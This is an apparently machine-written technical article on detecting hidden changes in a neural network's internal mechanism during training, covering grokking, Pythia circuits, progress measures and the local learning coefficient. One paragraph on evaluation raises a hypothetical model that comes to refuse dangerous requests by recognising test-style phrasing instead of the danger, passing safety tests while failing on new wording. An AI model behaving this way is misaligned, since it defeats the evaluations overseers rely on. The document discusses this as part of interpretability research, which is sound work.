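# Detecting silent mechanism replacement with progress measures and the local learning coefficient

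## How a network can change its method without a mark on the loss curve

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a program feeds the network examples, measures the error in its outputs, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce that error, repeating this for thousands or millions of steps. Nobody specifies the algorithm the network uses to turn inputs into outputs. The algorithm it uses for a task is called its mechanism for that task, and it can change during training. In silent mechanism replacement, one mechanism replaces another without leaving a distinct mark on the loss curve, the graph of error against training time that engineers use to monitor a run.

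Two kinds of tools are meant to detect such a change. A progress measure changes steadily while a mechanism forms, before performance changes, and researchers usually derive it from an existing understanding of that mechanism. The local learning coefficient (the coefficient, for short) is a geometric measure of how tightly the loss constrains the parameters near a solution, and researchers can estimate it without first understanding the mechanism.

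### A small transformer and its training run

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a language model small enough to follow closely. It is a transformer, the type of network behind current chatbots, with 3,355,016 parameters. It takes text as tokens (words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of 5,000) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. It has two layers, each with eight attention heads. At each position in the text, an attention head gathers information from earlier positions and passes it on. Unlike most transformers, this one has no MLP layers, which transform the information at each position separately.

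The loss at one position is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 5,000 tokens has a loss of about 8.5 nats, and a model that gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69. The loss curve plots the average of this quantity over all positions in all texts:

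$$\ell(w) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log p_w\left(t^i_{k+1} \mid t^i_1,\dots,t^i_k\right)$$

Here *w* stands for the parameters, *n* for the number of texts and *K* for their length, which was 1,024 tokens. Training loss is this average on the training text, test loss is the average on text the model never trained on, and out-of-distribution loss is the loss on inputs from a different source.

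The run lasted 50,000 steps of 100 texts each, about 5 billion tokens. The researchers saved a checkpoint, a copy of the parameters, every 10 steps so that they could examine the model at any stage. By about step 900, the model predicted largely from bigram statistics, which are how often each token follows the current one. Over the next few thousand steps, it learned common sequences of three and four tokens. By step 17,000, it had also learned to use repetition, so after a text that contained A B C and later A B, it predicted C.

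Four attention heads do this last job. Two "previous-token" heads in the first layer tag each position with the token that came before it, and two "induction" heads in the second layer use the tags to find the earlier occurrence and copy what followed. A circuit is a set of parts that together carry out a mechanism, and these four heads form the induction circuit.

Researchers test whether part of a model matters by ablating it, which means removing or overwriting its contribution and measuring how much the output worsens. Hoogland and colleagues set the positional embedding, the numbers that encode each token's position in the text, to zero at successive checkpoints. From about step 900, the ablated model's loss diverged from the intact model's, so the model was relying on word order from then on.

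Ablation can also test a whole circuit. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, used prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". They ran the model on the prompt while overwriting everything outside the candidate circuit with values from a prompt in which Mary gives the drink. If the model still gives Mary a higher probability than John, the circuit is enough to explain the behaviour. They looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the full model's performance.

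Ablations need a control, because damage of any kind can lower a score. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) tested the language model OLMo-2-1B on CopyColors, a multiple-choice task. Late in training, ablating the task's circuit at the study's 30% size setting cut accuracy from 93–98% to 28–30%, while ablating an equally large random set of components cut it to 38–63%. At the 10% setting, ablating the random set lowered accuracy as much as ablating the circuit.

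### Why the loss misses the change

The loss is an average over tokens, so a large improvement on a few of them barely changes it. If the model acquires a skill that matters on 0.1% of tokens and lowers the loss there by a full nat, which multiplies the probability of the right token by about 2.7, the total loss falls by only 0.001 nats. In the small transformer, one training batch holds about 102,000 predictions. If single-token losses have a standard deviation of 2.5 nats (an assumed but plausible figure) and tokens count as independent, the batch average varies by about 0.008 nats by chance, eight times the effect. A fixed test set removes that sampling noise, but the 0.001 drop still has to stand out on a curve that is falling for many other reasons.

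A smooth loss curve is weak evidence that nothing abrupt happened inside the network. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) argue that abrupt changes occur throughout training, each one a sudden drop in loss along some direction in parameter space or on some subset of the data. When the drops come at different times, their sum looks gradual, and the more drops there are, the harder each one is to see. Kangaslahti et al. define a hidden breakthrough as one that occurs where the ordinary loss curve is already flat, and they look for such breakthroughs by splitting up the loss.

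The other reason is that two different algorithms can give nearly the same outputs on the training distribution. In a text about Harry Potter, a model could predict "Potter" after "Harry" because the pair is common in its training data, or because the pair occurred earlier in the same text and the induction circuit copies it. The two methods usually agree, but they disagree on a text about a Harry with another surname. If such texts are rare, a model could switch from one method to the other with almost no change in loss.

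Where the two algorithms differ, the average loss reflects only the net effect. If a new mechanism lowers the loss by 1 nat on 0.1% of tokens and raises it by half a nat on another 0.2%, the average doesn't change, although the model now behaves differently on three tokens in every thousand.

### Three cases

How visible a change in mechanism is depends on which curves are plotted. In grokking, a network first memorises its training data and only much later comes to rely on a mechanism that generalises. By then the training loss is already low and nearly flat, but the test loss drops suddenly, so a plot of test loss reveals the change, though late.

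Training loss can keep falling smoothly while behaviour on unusual inputs reverses, which makes the change harder to notice. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) studies transformers that first approach ridge regression, a general statistical method, and then turn towards a solution that memorises the training tasks, so their out-of-distribution loss improves and later worsens. Hoogland and colleagues saw a similar reversal in a second, smaller model trained on regression problems. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000, it kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. They did not identify a new algorithm behind this, and a reversal in behaviour does not by itself prove that one mechanism replaced another.

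In the remaining case, all measured performance stays the same. Tigges and colleagues found something close to this in Pythia, a public family of language models with 154 saved checkpoints each. In the model with 160 million parameters, one head (layer 4, head 6) began copying the right name in the John-and-Mary task after about 4 billion tokens of training, then abruptly stopped at 30 billion. Another head, which raises the probability of the next item in a sequence such as Friday after Thursday, lost that behaviour towards the end of training, just as a head in a later layer showed more of it. Performance on the tasks held steady throughout.

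To check whether the algorithm had stayed the same, the researchers worked out the steps of the finished circuit for the name task and measured how much the model still depended on each one at every checkpoint. The scores stayed stable once the circuit had formed, generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that produce the final answer. Parts changed places while the mechanism persisted, so this is not mechanism replacement in the sense used here, but it does show that a substantial internal reshuffle can leave task scores unchanged. The stability result comes from one simple task in one model family, and Tigges and colleagues expect that harder tasks, which allow more than one algorithm, may behave differently. A confirmed replacement of the algorithm with every measured score unchanged would be much stronger evidence, but much harder to find, because no behavioural test would show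 where to look.

### Forming, growing and replacing

A mechanism can form without replacing another, and its effect can keep growing long after it forms. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) reports an example, again from Pythia's 160-million-parameter model and prompts in which one name appears twice. Early in training the model tends to copy the repeated name, which is the wrong answer, and its task score dips below chance. Later a particular head learns to suppress the repeated name. The head's attention to the second mention of the name rose from 0.009 at step 2,000, when the task score was at its lowest, to 0.849 at step 3,000. Its direct effect on the name's score strengthened from −0.034 to −1.338 over the same interval, then reached −4.590 at step 5,000 and −6.220 at the end of training, step 143,000. The change was not silent either, since the dip is visible when the task is run at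 enough checkpoints.

These figures follow only the new head, so on their own they cannot settle whether the copying stopped or merely lost out. To establish replacement, someone has to measure the old mechanism as well as the new one, on the same inputs:

| | Effect of ablating the old mechanism | Effect of ablating the new mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Formation | steady | rises from zero |
| Growth | steady | already above zero, rises further |
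| Replacement | falls towards zero | rises and takes over |

Real networks don't always fit this table neatly. If two mechanisms can each do the job alone, ablating either one may do little harm, and the old one may look inactive while it still works as a backup. Only ablating both together then reveals the dependence. Tigges and colleagues think it plausible that such self-repair helped keep Pythia's scores stable. The stages can also be far apart in time. In grokking, the general mechanism grows while the network still relies on memorisation, and the memorising parts disappear later.

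### Why an earlier test may not carry over

A safety test examines one checkpoint, but training often continues afterwards, and some models keep changing after release. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, points out that an evaluation then describes an earlier snapshot, and that the mechanism behind a behaviour may change without any change in measured performance. For example, a model might at first refuse dangerous requests because it recognises the danger, and later because it recognises phrasing common in tests. Both versions would pass the test, but only the earlier one would still refuse when a user words the request in a new way.

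Barez and colleagues note that explanations of a model's internals have the same limit, since an explanation validated at one checkpoint may fail at another. The Pythia findings are somewhat reassuring, because the explanation of the name task held across hundreds of billions of training tokens. Researchers don't yet know how often such explanations fail for behaviours that matter to safety, and finding out requires a measure that can detect a change in mechanism.

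### What to ask of a detector

Four questions separate a useful detector from a curve that happens to wiggle at an interesting moment.

1. Does it move when the mechanism changes? The ordinary loss often fails here, for the reasons above. A detector that responds only when a new mechanism forms can also miss the decline of the old one.

2. Does it stay still otherwise? A detector that tracks individual heads would have raised an alarm over Pythia's name task, where the heads changed and the algorithm did not. Barez and colleagues warn of a related error: the internal directions that encode concepts drift during training, so a comparison of two checkpoints can report a difference where nothing of substance has changed.

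3. Does it date the change? No detector can be more precise than the spacing of the checkpoints. In the small transformer that is 10 steps, about a million tokens. In Pythia it is 1,000 steps for most of training, about 2 billion tokens. The choice of metric matters as well. Exact-match accuracy can jump while the probability of the right answer rises smoothly, and in that case the date of the jump is partly a product of the scoring rule. Some changes may have no single date, because many heads shift gradually and only their combined effect looks sudden.

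4. Must someone know the mechanism beforehand? For progress measures the answer is usually yes: researchers take apart the finished network, work out what to measure, and then go back through the checkpoints. That makes the reading easy to interpret, but it cannot reveal a mechanism that nobody has thought to look for. The coefficient needs no such preparation. In exchange, as Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge, it can indicate that something changed and leave the work of finding out what.

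## Progress measures taken from a reverse-engineered circuit

The idea of hidden progress comes from a task called sparse parity, on which Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*. The input is a string of *n* bits, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of *k* of them. The network is not told which *k*. With *n* = 40 and *k* = 3, there are 9,880 possible triples. A network that has found only two of the three bits still does no better than chance, because the third flips the answer half the time.

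Networks of several designs learned sparse parity, the task of computing the parity of an unknown subset of *k* bits from an input of *n* bits. Their loss stayed flat for a long time and then dropped abruptly. The number of steps before the drop grew roughly like *n* raised to a multiple of *k*. Guessing subsets at random would take a comparable time, so the loss curve alone is not enough to rule out that the network found the answer by luck. Barak and colleagues argued that the network gets steadily closer to the solution during the plateau.

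For example, suppose the input has five bits and the label is *x*₁*x*₂. Take a hidden neuron whose five weights all equal 1, so that it is active when the bits sum to more than zero. Averaged over all 32 inputs, the first training step raises the weights on the two secret bits, *x*₁ and *x*₂, in proportion to 3/16 and lowers the other three in proportion to 1/16. Barak and colleagues call this kind of difference a Fourier gap. One step hardly changes the network's output, but the differences add up over many steps. The loss falls only once the neuron depends mostly on the secret bits. With longer inputs, both numbers shrink and the noise from finite batches takes longer to average out.

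The proofs cover less than the experiments. Barak and colleagues proved that training succeeds for an ordinary network with one hidden layer, but they assumed a specially chosen initialisation and batches large enough (on the order of *n*ᵏ examples) that the gap is immediately distinguishable from noise. They also proved that the error stays close to 50% for nearly all of training in a simplified network, which multiplies *k* linear functions that each read a separate block of bits. In practice, they measured hidden progress by the distance the weights had moved from their starting values, which grows during the plateau.

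When the network gets fresh examples at every step, it has no fixed training set to memorise, so the parity mechanism forms without replacing another. Barak and colleagues also trained on small fixed samples and saw grokking. To study the transition from memorising to generalising, we need to know what the network does before and after it.

### A transformer that adds modulo 113

Power and colleagues first reported grokking in 2022, in small transformers trained on arithmetic-like tasks. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) chose one such task, addition modulo 113, and worked out the trained network's algorithm from its weights. Addition modulo 113 adds two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracts 113 if the total is 113 or more, so 50 + 70 gives 7.

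The model was a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and an MLP layer of 512 neurons. It read the two numbers and an equals sign and produced a score, called a logit, for each of the 113 possible answers. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, about 3,830, and kept the rest for testing. Training lasted 40,000 epochs, each a single step on all the training pairs.

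They also used weight decay, which at their settings (a decay of 1 and a learning rate of 0.001) shrinks every weight by 0.1% per step. A weight therefore decays toward zero unless the gradient keeps restoring it.

The network soon got every training pair right but failed on the test pairs until around epoch 10,000, when test accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Nanda and colleagues saw the same delay with all five random seeds they tried.

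### Addition on a circle

The trained network represents numbers as rotations. On a clock face with 113 marks, turning the hand by one number of marks and then by another adds the two numbers modulo 113. The network does this on several clocks at once, each with its own frequency *k*. On clock *k*, the number *a* turns the hand by the angle *w*ₖ*a*, where *w*ₖ = 2π*k*/113. The computation has four steps.

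1. The embedding, which turns each input number into a list of values, stores the position of each hand: cos(*w*ₖ*a*), sin(*w*ₖ*a*), and the same for *b*.

2. The attention heads and the MLP layer multiply these values and combine the products, which gives the position after both turns. With α = *w*ₖ*a* and β = *w*ₖ*b* for the two angles:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

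$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

3. For every candidate answer *c*, the output weights turn the hand back by the angle γ = *w*ₖ*c*:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta-\gamma) = \cos(\alpha+\beta)\cos\gamma + \sin(\alpha+\beta)\sin\gamma$$

4. The network adds these cosines over all its frequencies. At the correct answer every hand is back at its starting point, so every cosine equals 1.

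The main network used five frequencies, *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which Nanda and colleagues call the key frequencies. One frequency would be enough in principle, since its cosine reaches 1 only at the right answer, but the margin over the next-best answer would be tiny. The table shows the calculation for 50 + 70 at the right answer, 7, and at two wrong ones, with equal weight on each frequency.

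| Frequency *k* | *c* = 7 (right) | *c* = 15 | *c* = 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| Sum | 5 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

With frequency 14 alone, the wrong answer 15 scores almost as high as the right answer, 7. With all five frequencies together, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores above 2.6.

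The weights, logits and ablations all support the claim that the network computes this. The output weights are almost entirely built from sine and cosine waves at the five frequencies, with a remainder under 0.55% of their size. A weighted sum of the five cosines explains 95% of the variance in the logits. The ablations are stronger evidence, because they test what the network's performance depends on. Removing any one key frequency from the logits raised the loss sharply. Removing everything except the key frequencies lowered the test loss by 70%, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.2 × 10⁻⁸, so the rest of the computation was slightly harmful.

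The networks trained from the other four seeds learned the same algorithm, but each used a different set of three or four key frequencies. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53.

### Restricted and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues then applied the same ablations to earlier checkpoints. Let ℓ(*a*, *b*) be the list of 113 logits for a pair. Any such function of *a* and *b* is a sum of waves of different frequencies, a Fourier decomposition. Write ℓ_key for the part made of waves in *a* + *b* at the five key frequencies, and ℓ₀ for the constant part, which is the same for every pair. The two measures are then

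$$L_{\text{restricted}} = \text{mean loss of } (\ell_0 + \ell_{\text{key}}), \qquad L_{\text{excluded}} = \text{mean training loss of } (\ell - \ell_{\text{key}})$$

Restricted loss is the model's loss when only the key frequencies are kept, so it is low when the Fourier mechanism can do the task by itself. Excluded loss is the loss when only the key frequencies are removed. A memorised table of answers should not depend on particular frequencies, so removing a few should barely damage it. Excluded loss is therefore low when memorisation alone can produce the training answers. The researchers compute it on the training pairs because memorisation helps only there.

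They followed these curves alongside the ordinary losses and the sum of squared weights, and divided the run into three phases.

| | Memorisation (epochs 0–1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400–9,400) | Cleanup (9,400–14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | falls | flat | stays low |
| Test loss | high | flat, still high | drops suddenly |
| Restricted loss | high | starts to fall | keeps falling |
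| Excluded loss | falls | rises | levels off |
| Sum of squared weights | – | falls smoothly | falls sharply |

In the first phase, excluded loss falls together with training loss, so the network is fitting its training pairs without the frequencies it will later depend on. For the next 8,000 epochs, training and test loss barely change, but both new measures do. Then test loss drops sharply, which earlier observers had called grokking.

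Restricted and excluded loss have to be read together with training loss. Excluded loss rose, so the network had not simply added the Fourier mechanism alongside its memorised answers. If it had, removing the key frequencies would have left those answers in place and excluded loss would have stayed low. Training loss stayed flat, so another mechanism must have taken over as the memorised answers decayed, and the fall in restricted loss indicates that this was the Fourier mechanism. Within the training data, one mechanism therefore replaced another over thousands of epochs without a distinct change in either the training or test loss curve.

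Test loss stays high through most of this because the memorising weights still add noise to the scores on unseen pairs. Nanda and colleagues checked this by measuring accuracy with only the key frequencies kept, and found that the stripped network could generalise before the full one did. The jump in test accuracy marks the removal of the old mechanism, so using it to date the new mechanism would give a date thousands of epochs too late.

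Weight decay seems to drive the change from memorisation to the Fourier algorithm. A memorised table needs more weight for each additional pair, while the Fourier algorithm needs the same amount however many pairs it handles, so with enough pairs the general solution achieves the same training loss with smaller weights. Without weight decay, the network memorised and never grokked, and excluded loss did not rise in the plotted run, which also serves as a negative control. Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, could also produce grokking in place of weight decay. Networks trained on 60% or more of the pairs generalised immediately, while those trained on 10% or 20% had not generalised after 40,000 epochs.

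### What the measures need in advance

Nanda and colleagues read the key frequencies off the finished network's output weights, so nobody could have tracked restricted loss live during that first run. Applying these frequencies to earlier checkpoints also assumes that the network never relied on others. If it had used another frequency halfway through training and then dropped it, restricted loss would have left that frequency out, and its effect on excluded loss would have been mistaken for memorisation. This is plausible because the finished embedding contains a sixth frequency that the later parts of the network hardly use.

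A footnote in the same work describes a version of excluded loss that doesn't require a finished network. This version uses the largest of the excluded losses computed separately for each of the 56 possible frequencies, and the researchers found that it gave broadly similar curves. It still requires knowing that the algorithm uses frequencies, which they learned by taking a finished network apart by hand.

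The measures are also specific to one task. Within modular addition they carry over fairly well, because networks with a different prime, a different share of training data or a second layer mostly converged on variants of the same algorithm. The fit was weaker outside the main setting. The cosine sum explained 84–92% of the variance in the logits for the two-layer networks and only 71–74% for networks trained with light dropout. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that a task with a different solution would need a new analysis, and that theirs took a great deal of manual effort.

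The measures also cannot predict when the jump will come. Memorisation ended at around epoch 1,400 in all five runs, but circuit formation and cleanup came at different times in each. A falling restricted loss indicates that the Fourier mechanism is growing, but nobody knows how low it must go before test loss drops, and Nanda and colleagues write that they lack any general notion of a critical point. Even without a date, thousands of epochs' notice that a new mechanism is on its way would be a useful warning.

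Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Progress Measures*, object that Fourier-based measures are too complicated to be practical. They propose the average distance between the embeddings of neighbouring numbers, which is simple to compute:

$$\text{MED} = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=0}^{p-1}\lVert \phi(i+1)-\phi(i)\rVert$$

where φ(*i*) is the embedding of the number *i* and *p* is the prime. They report that the curve is nearly identical to the test loss curve. For someone who wants early notice, that is a weakness, because a curve that moves together with test loss gives none. The measure also falls whenever all the embeddings shrink, and weight decay shrinks them anyway. It depends on the order of the numbers too, so it is tied to arithmetic much as the Fourier measures are. Gu and colleagues define a progress measure as any quantity from which some rule can tell whether the phenomenon has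 occurred. Test loss itself meets that definition, which leaves out the requirement that makes these measures useful here: they should move first.

### Features that change while the training loss is level

In the modular-addition run, the training loss was flat because it had almost reached zero. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, show that a network can also change while its loss stays flat at some distance from zero, at least in small networks with a particular training rule.

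Once a network ranks the right answer first on every training pair, the loss depends only on how confident the network is in those answers. With 31 possible answers, a loss of 1.5 nats corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.22 for the right answer, which can still be the highest of the 31. The hidden features can therefore change while the loss stays level, as long as average confidence on the training pairs stays the same.

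Kumar and Sankaranarayanan trained networks with one hidden layer of 512 neurons on addition modulo 31, with 768 training pairs and 193 held out. They ran 20 networks, each with a new initialisation and a new split of the pairs. They fixed the settings and the window to examine, updates 4,500 to 12,000, before drawing these networks. With enough freedom to choose the window afterwards, someone can usually find a flat stretch with something interesting in it.

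They followed two quantities. The first, the Fourier fraction, is the share of the variation in hidden activity that depends only on the sum *a* + *b*. Computing it requires knowing the task's rule but not the key frequencies, so unlike restricted loss it does not depend on the finished network. For the second, they fitted a new output layer to the hidden features at each checkpoint by ridge regression, using only training pairs, and tested it on the held-out pairs without installing it in the network. If the refitted layer does well and the network does badly, the features already support the right answers but the network's own output layer is not yet using them.

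Inside the window, all 20 networks classified every training pair correctly at every update, and the training loss varied by 6.33% to 7.81%. Held-out accuracy rose from zero to between 91.7% and 98.4%, and the Fourier fraction rose from about 0.02 to 0.115. The refit first recorded 90% accuracy at update 6,500 in every run, while the networks reached it between updates 9,631 and 11,665. The refit therefore gave more than 3,000 updates of warning, and it didn't require anyone to work out the algorithm.

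Two theorems show that this coexistence is possible in principle. In one, the loss stays within about 0.02 nats of its value for pure guessing while held-out accuracy goes from zero to one. In the other, the loss stays within 5% of any positive level chosen beforehand, and the refit becomes accurate at the first update while the network recovers only at the end. Both theorems need specially constructed initial weights and very wide networks, with the first requiring over 500,000 hidden neurons for the prime 101. Neither shows that training from random weights would reach such a starting point, so evidence for ordinary networks has to come from experiments.

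The results depend heavily on the training recipe. The updates to the hidden weights have a fixed length (apart from weight decay) however small the gradient is, so the weights can keep moving on a plateau where ordinary gradient descent would slow down. Under Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's related criterion for deeper networks, 117 of 120 runs with three to five hidden layers passed at the prime 31. Changing the prime to 23, doubling the width to 512 or replacing the update rule, with the rest of the recipe unchanged, produced no passes.

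A one-layer transformer at the prime 113 generalised while its training loss rose by a median of 33%, and it got every training pair right throughout. The loss rose only when the researchers let a multiplier on the outputs decay slowly. With no multiplier, it fell by 7–10% while held-out accuracy rose. Two-layer transformers began to get some training pairs wrong after they had generalised, and none passed.

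The refit did not fully carry over to the transformer either. It trailed the network in every run, by a median of 1,200 updates at the 50% mark. Limiting the refit to the eight frequencies with the most energy on the training pairs put it ahead again, by a median of 700 updates, and limiting the network's outputs to those frequencies gave about the same lead. In the transformer, the early warning therefore returned only when the measure used knowledge of how the network represents the task.

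The Fourier fraction and the refit track the useful features as they grow. Unlike excluded loss, neither measures how much a network still relies on memorised pairs at a given update. A Fourier fraction of 0.115 means most of the hidden activity still varies with something other than the sum. That does not indicate failure, since a theoretically optimal solution in a closely related network has a fraction of only 0.4.

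### Measures that assume nothing about the algorithm

In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) go further and don't use the task's structure at all. They split a network into an encoder, made up of every layer before the last, and a readout, which is the last layer. The encoder turns an input into a list of numbers, and the readout turns those numbers into scores for the possible answers. The researchers argue that grokking happens because the readout adapts to the training data quickly while the encoder improves slowly.

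Their main measure for the encoder is the critical dimension. Inputs that share a correct answer form a cloud of encoder outputs. If the clouds for different answers are well apart, a flat boundary can still separate them after a random projection into far fewer dimensions. The critical dimension is roughly the number of dimensions at which this works half the time, so a lower value means better-separated answers. For the readout, they use the alignment between the encoder's features and the labels, calculated separately on training and test data. A large gap between the two indicates that updates to the readout fit the training examples at the expense of the others. They also fit a new readout at each checkpoint, much like the refit above.

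The researchers applied these measures to addition modulo 113, combining permutations of five objects, and sparse parity with three secret bits out of 40. They trained plain multilayer networks, and transformers where the task allowed it, with three seeds each.

In every combination of task and network, part of the critical dimension's total decline came before test accuracy started to rise, roughly 20–80% on the training data and 5–50% on the test data. This conflicts with a strict reading of one influential account of grokking, which holds that the features stay nearly fixed until the jump and only then reorganise. The lower ends of those ranges matter for detection, because they show that the measure can change little before the jump in some settings. The alignment gap usually peaked between perfect training accuracy and the start of the jump, then shrank as grokking finished. It was much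 smaller in comparison runs without grokking.

Chou and colleagues also used the measures to identify a case that only looked like grokking. Earlier work had produced a delayed jump in test accuracy on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, by multiplying the initial weights by more than four and training on 1,000 of the 60,000 available images. Test accuracy ended around 80%, while a much simpler classifier gets close to 98% on MNIST. Before the jump, the critical dimension rose and a freshly fitted readout lost accuracy, which showed that the encoder was getting worse. With ordinary initial weights and the full dataset, both the delay and these warning signs disappeared. Chou and colleagues could not have made this distinction with restricted loss, because it is built from a known circuit and no one had one for the digits.

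These general measures cover only the last layer, so they detect a change in an earlier layer only if it alters the last layer's input. They also require every input to have a known correct class, so they suit arithmetic and digit recognition better than open-ended text.

These measures also don't show which circuit a network uses. Chou and colleagues found that the clouds shift in opposite ways in transformers and in multilayer networks, which suggests that the two solve the same task differently, but the shifts don't show what either network computes. A network could also keep the same critical dimension throughout if it replaced one algorithm with another that separates the answers equally well. The local learning coefficient also changes during grokking, but it doesn't show what the network computes either.

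## The local learning coefficient and how it is estimated

The local learning coefficient is based on a network's parameters, unlike the measures so far, which are based on its outputs or internal activity. Many parameter settings near the trained one usually fit the data almost as well. The coefficient measures how fast this set of settings shrinks as the required fit gets closer. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) adapted it from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which different parameters can give the same predictions.

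Neural networks have this property for several reasons, and *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) lists some of them. A ReLU, a common type of neuron, outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling its incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights therefore leaves every prediction unchanged. If a neuron outputs zero on every input in the data, its outgoing weights can take any value without changing the predictions on that data. Which neurons are inactive depends on the data, so the coefficient does too.

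### Counting the nearby settings that fit

Let *w*\* be a local minimum of the loss, a point that no small change of the parameters improves. Choose a tolerance ε and let *V*(ε) be the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is less than ε above the loss at *w*\*. As ε shrinks towards zero, the volume follows a law of the form

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,(\log 1/\varepsilon)^{m-1}$$

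The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, *c* is a constant, and *m* is a whole number called the multiplicity. When *m* = 1, the logarithm drops out and the volume is proportional to ε^λ.

With one or two parameters, the volume is a length or an area that anyone can work out by hand.

| Loss | Settings within tolerance ε | Size | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| *u*² + *v*² | a disc of radius √ε | πε | 1 |
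| (*u* + *v*)² | a strip of fixed length, with width proportional to √ε | proportional to ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |
| *u*⁴ | an interval from −ε^(1/4) to ε^(1/4) | 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 |

If the tolerance becomes 100 times stricter, the disc loses 99% of its area, the strip loses 90%, and the interval loses 68% of its length. In the strip, raising *u* and lowering *v* by the same amount changes nothing, so the two parameters count as one. λ is the number of extra bits needed to specify the solution each time the tolerance halves.

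When the loss is a sum of terms in separate parameters, their coefficients add. Each direction in which the loss rises quadratically contributes 1/2, each quartic direction contributes 1/4, and an unused parameter contributes nothing, so *u*² + *v*⁴ + *w*⁴ has a coefficient of 1. The maximum for *d* parameters is *d*/2, which would be about 1.68 million for the two-layer language model described earlier. A lower coefficient means more degeneracy, which is the freedom to change parameters without raising the loss.

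### What curvature misses

The usual description of a minimum is the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. Its trace is the sum of these curvatures, and its rank is the number of them that are nonzero.

The Hessian trace measures steepness, which does not affect the coefficient. The loss *au*² + *bv*² has a trace of 2*a* + 2*b*, but its coefficient is 1 for any positive *a* and *b*. Rescaling the weights around a ReLU neuron changes the curvatures without changing the network's predictions. Lau and colleagues prove that the coefficient stays the same under any such smooth, reversible change of parameters.

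The Hessian's rank also ignores steepness, but it does not distinguish a quartic direction from an unused parameter. Hoogland and colleagues compare *u*⁴ + *v*⁴ with *u*²*v*⁴. Both have a Hessian of zeros at the origin, so their rank and trace are zero, but their local learning coefficients are 1/2 and 1/4. The second landscape has far more low-loss volume near the minimum because the loss is zero along both axes.

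### From a volume to an average loss

Nobody can measure a volume directly in a space with millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues instead draw random parameter settings near a checkpoint, favouring those with low loss, and measure how much higher the loss is on average than at the checkpoint. They draw from the distribution

$$p(w) \propto \exp\left\{-n\beta L_n(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\right\}$$

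where *L*ₙ is the average loss over *n* examples. The inverse temperature β sets how strongly the draws favour low loss, and the localisation strength γ sets how strongly they stay near *w*\*. The estimate is

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\left[\,\text{average of } L_n(w) - L_n(w^*)\right]$$

A short calculation shows why this recovers the exponent λ. It uses τ for *n*β and leaves out the pull towards *w*\*. If *V*(ε) = *c*ε^λ, the density of volume at height ε above the minimum is proportional to ε^(λ−1). The sampling distribution multiplies this by *e*^(−τε), so the average height is λ/τ, and multiplying by τ gives λ.

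To draw the samples, Lau and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles ordinary training with added noise.

1. Start at the checkpoint *w*\* and record its loss.

2. Pick a random batch of examples, compute the loss on it, and record that loss.

3. Move the parameters a little way down the gradient, pull them slightly back towards *w*\*, and add a random nudge to each one:

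$$\Delta w = \frac{\eta}{2}\left[-n\beta\,\nabla L_{\text{batch}}(w) + \gamma(w^*-w)\right] + \text{Gaussian noise of variance } \eta$$

4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times and discard the early part of the run.

5. Average the remaining losses, subtract the loss at *w*\*, and multiply by *n*β.

Each sampling step takes about as much compute as a training step. For the two-layer language model, Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 chains of 200 steps at every checkpoint they measured, which took around 200 hours on one GPU for the whole training run. Repeat runs with fewer chains took about 2 hours each on a TPU.

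The theory assumes that the samples stay inside a fixed ball around *w*\*, but the algorithm only pulls them toward *w*\*, so they can leave the ball. Lau and colleagues conjecture that both approaches give the same coefficient for suitable γ. Their experiments are consistent with this, but it has not been proved.

### Choosing the settings

According to Lau and colleagues, the step size η matters most. If it is too small, the sampler doesn't reach its typical loss before the run ends, and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, numerical errors push the estimate up or make it overflow. To detect these errors, they compute an acceptance probability, a standard statistic that falls when a sampler's steps become inaccurate, and aim for an average between 0.9 and 0.95. Computing it on one step in twenty is enough.

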